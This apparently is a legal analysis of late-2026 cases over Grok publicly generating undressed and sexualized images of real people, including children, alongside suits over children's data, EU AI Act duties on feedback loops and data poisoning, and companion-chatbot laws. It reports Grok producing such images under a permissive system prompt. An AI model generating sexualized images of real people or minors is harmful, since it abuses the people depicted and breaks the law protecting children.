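In late December 2025, users of X began asking Grok to undress people in photographs, and Grok published the results in public threads. Some of the pictures showed children. The Los Angeles Times article *Elon Musk company bot apologizes for sharing sexualized images of children* reports that this broke xAI's acceptable use rules, and that India gave X 72 hours to report what it was doing or risk losing legal immunity there. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*,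 cites a figure of 23,000 or more images of child sexual abuse from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. No court has tested that figure.

The table shows how far the main cases had got by early December 2026.

| Authority | Question or allegation | Stage |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the British media regulator | Whether X met its duty to protect people from illegal content | Investigation opened in January; still undecided in October |
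| European Commission | Whether X properly assessed and reduced the risks from Grok | No decision |
| Virginia and Oregon | That Musk's companies broke consumer protection law | Suits filed on 23 November |
| New Mexico | That users made sexual images of real children in the state with Grok, and that xAI misused residents' personal data | Suit filed |

Grok's owner has changed the product during Ofcom's investigation. bdnews24 (2026) reported on 14 October that the company had stopped people in Britain from using the separate Grok app to view, generate or share pornography. It had also barred its companion chatbots from sexually explicit conversations. The company may have wanted to reduce the risk of a penalty, but the changes don't prove that the earlier version was illegal.

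The European case depends on whether X had to include Grok in its risk reports, a question that affects any platform with a built-in chatbot. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to identify and reduce the risks from their services. Vergnolle found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse images as a low risk. She argues that Grok is either part of X or closely enough connected that X had to include it. Her argument is persuasive for the Grok account that replies to posts on X, but less obviously so for the separate app. This is a scholar's opinion, and the Commission has not yet decided.

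In the American suits, the states focus on the company's conduct as well as its users'. Rankin (2026), in *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*, reports Virginia's claim that the companies left out safeguards that most developers use, then made misleading statements in January about the limits they had added. Virginia also cites Grok's system prompt, which included an instruction to "assume good intent" and a statement that words such as "girl" don't necessarily mean a person is under age. After the outcry, the company restricted image generation to paying users, which Virginia says only made the abuse profitable.

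The company, now called SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such images are "abhorrent" and that people who try to make them should be prosecuted. It said it acted promptly to tighten its protections when "bad actors" found ways to misuse the tool. Users who ask for sexual images of children may well be guilty of crimes, but that doesn't settle whether the company told the truth about its safeguards.

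Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each wilful violation and plans to prove the number of violations at trial. If the court counted 10,000, the penalty would be $25 million. New Mexico is seeking $5,000 per violation, according to Minval. All three states also want the companies to give up profits from the alleged violations.

These suits give a company a reason to be careful about what it promises. In *Bouck*, the judge rejected a breach-of-contract claim because Meta had only expressed a hope of preventing fraud in its terms. A company that says "We have blocked this" is making a much more specific statement, which a state can check by typing the same request again.

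### Misuse of personal data

A company can break the law by training a chatbot on conversations without proper consent, as Lee Luda's makers did, even if the chatbot never repeats anything private. The new American lawsuits raise a similar question about children.

On 13 October 2026 a mother and her two children filed a proposed class action against OpenAI in a federal court in California over its alleged collection of children's data. According to Bernard and Hendrix, the eight states alleged in their own suits the next day that OpenAI collected and used children's data without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out which users were children. Montana's suit relies partly on the state's privacy law.

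The dispute over checking ages matters because a company that never asks can say that it didn't know a user's age. The federal Children's Online Privacy Protection Act generally requires a parent's consent before a service collects data from a child under 13, but for a service aimed at the general public, this applies only if the company actually knows the user's age. If courts accept the states' argument, failing to find out would itself be a fault. Letting users opt out of training would then be a weak defence, since a ten-year-old can't give the consent that the law requires from a parent.

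Losing such a case could be expensive for a company that retrains on its logs, because a court that ordered a full remedy might require it to retrain the model without the children's conversations. The training records it keeps to defend against poisoning would help it comply.

### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (2024) addresses systems that learn after release. Developers must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become input for later operation, which the Act calls a feedback loop. A chatbot that retrained on users' replies to its insults would be an example. Developers must also protect the system against outsiders who exploit its weaknesses, including, where appropriate, by measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning.

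However, Article 15 applies only to high-risk systems, and most chatbots aren't in that class. The Act classes systems as high-risk mainly by their purpose, such as selecting job applicants, marking students or deciding who gets credit, but it also includes certain safety-related uses in regulated products. A recruitment bot like Olivia would probably count if it ranked or rejected applicants. Tay and the kitchen shop's bot would not have. The Act does require providers of ordinary chatbots to tell people they are dealing with a machine, unless this is obvious.

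The EU's duties for high-risk AI systems were due to apply to most listed uses from August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The EU's ban on AI tools that undress people in photographs took effect sooner, in the first week of December 2026.

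Some American states regulate companion chatbots directly. California's SB 243, in force since January 2026, covers chatbots that can meet a person's social needs and keep up a relationship over many conversations. Operators must tell users that the chatbot is artificial if a reasonable person might be misled. They must also have a published procedure for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, which includes referring users at risk to crisis services. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must remind the user at least every three hours that the chatbot isn't human and that they should take a break. It must also take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images for minors or telling them to engage in sexual conduct. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for the greater of actual damages or $1,000 per violation.

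Since November 2025, New York has required companion chatbots to detect signs of suicidal thoughts and refer users to help. The state's attorney general enforces the law, whereas California also lets injured people sue.

SB 243 would not have helped most of the Replika users who complained of harassment, because its rules on sexual content protect only users the operator knows are minors. An adult who told a companion chatbot to stop would need another legal claim, such as one for false advertising if the company had said the "friend" setting prevented flirting. SB 243 does not cover the kitchen shop's bot, because California exempts bots used only for customer service.
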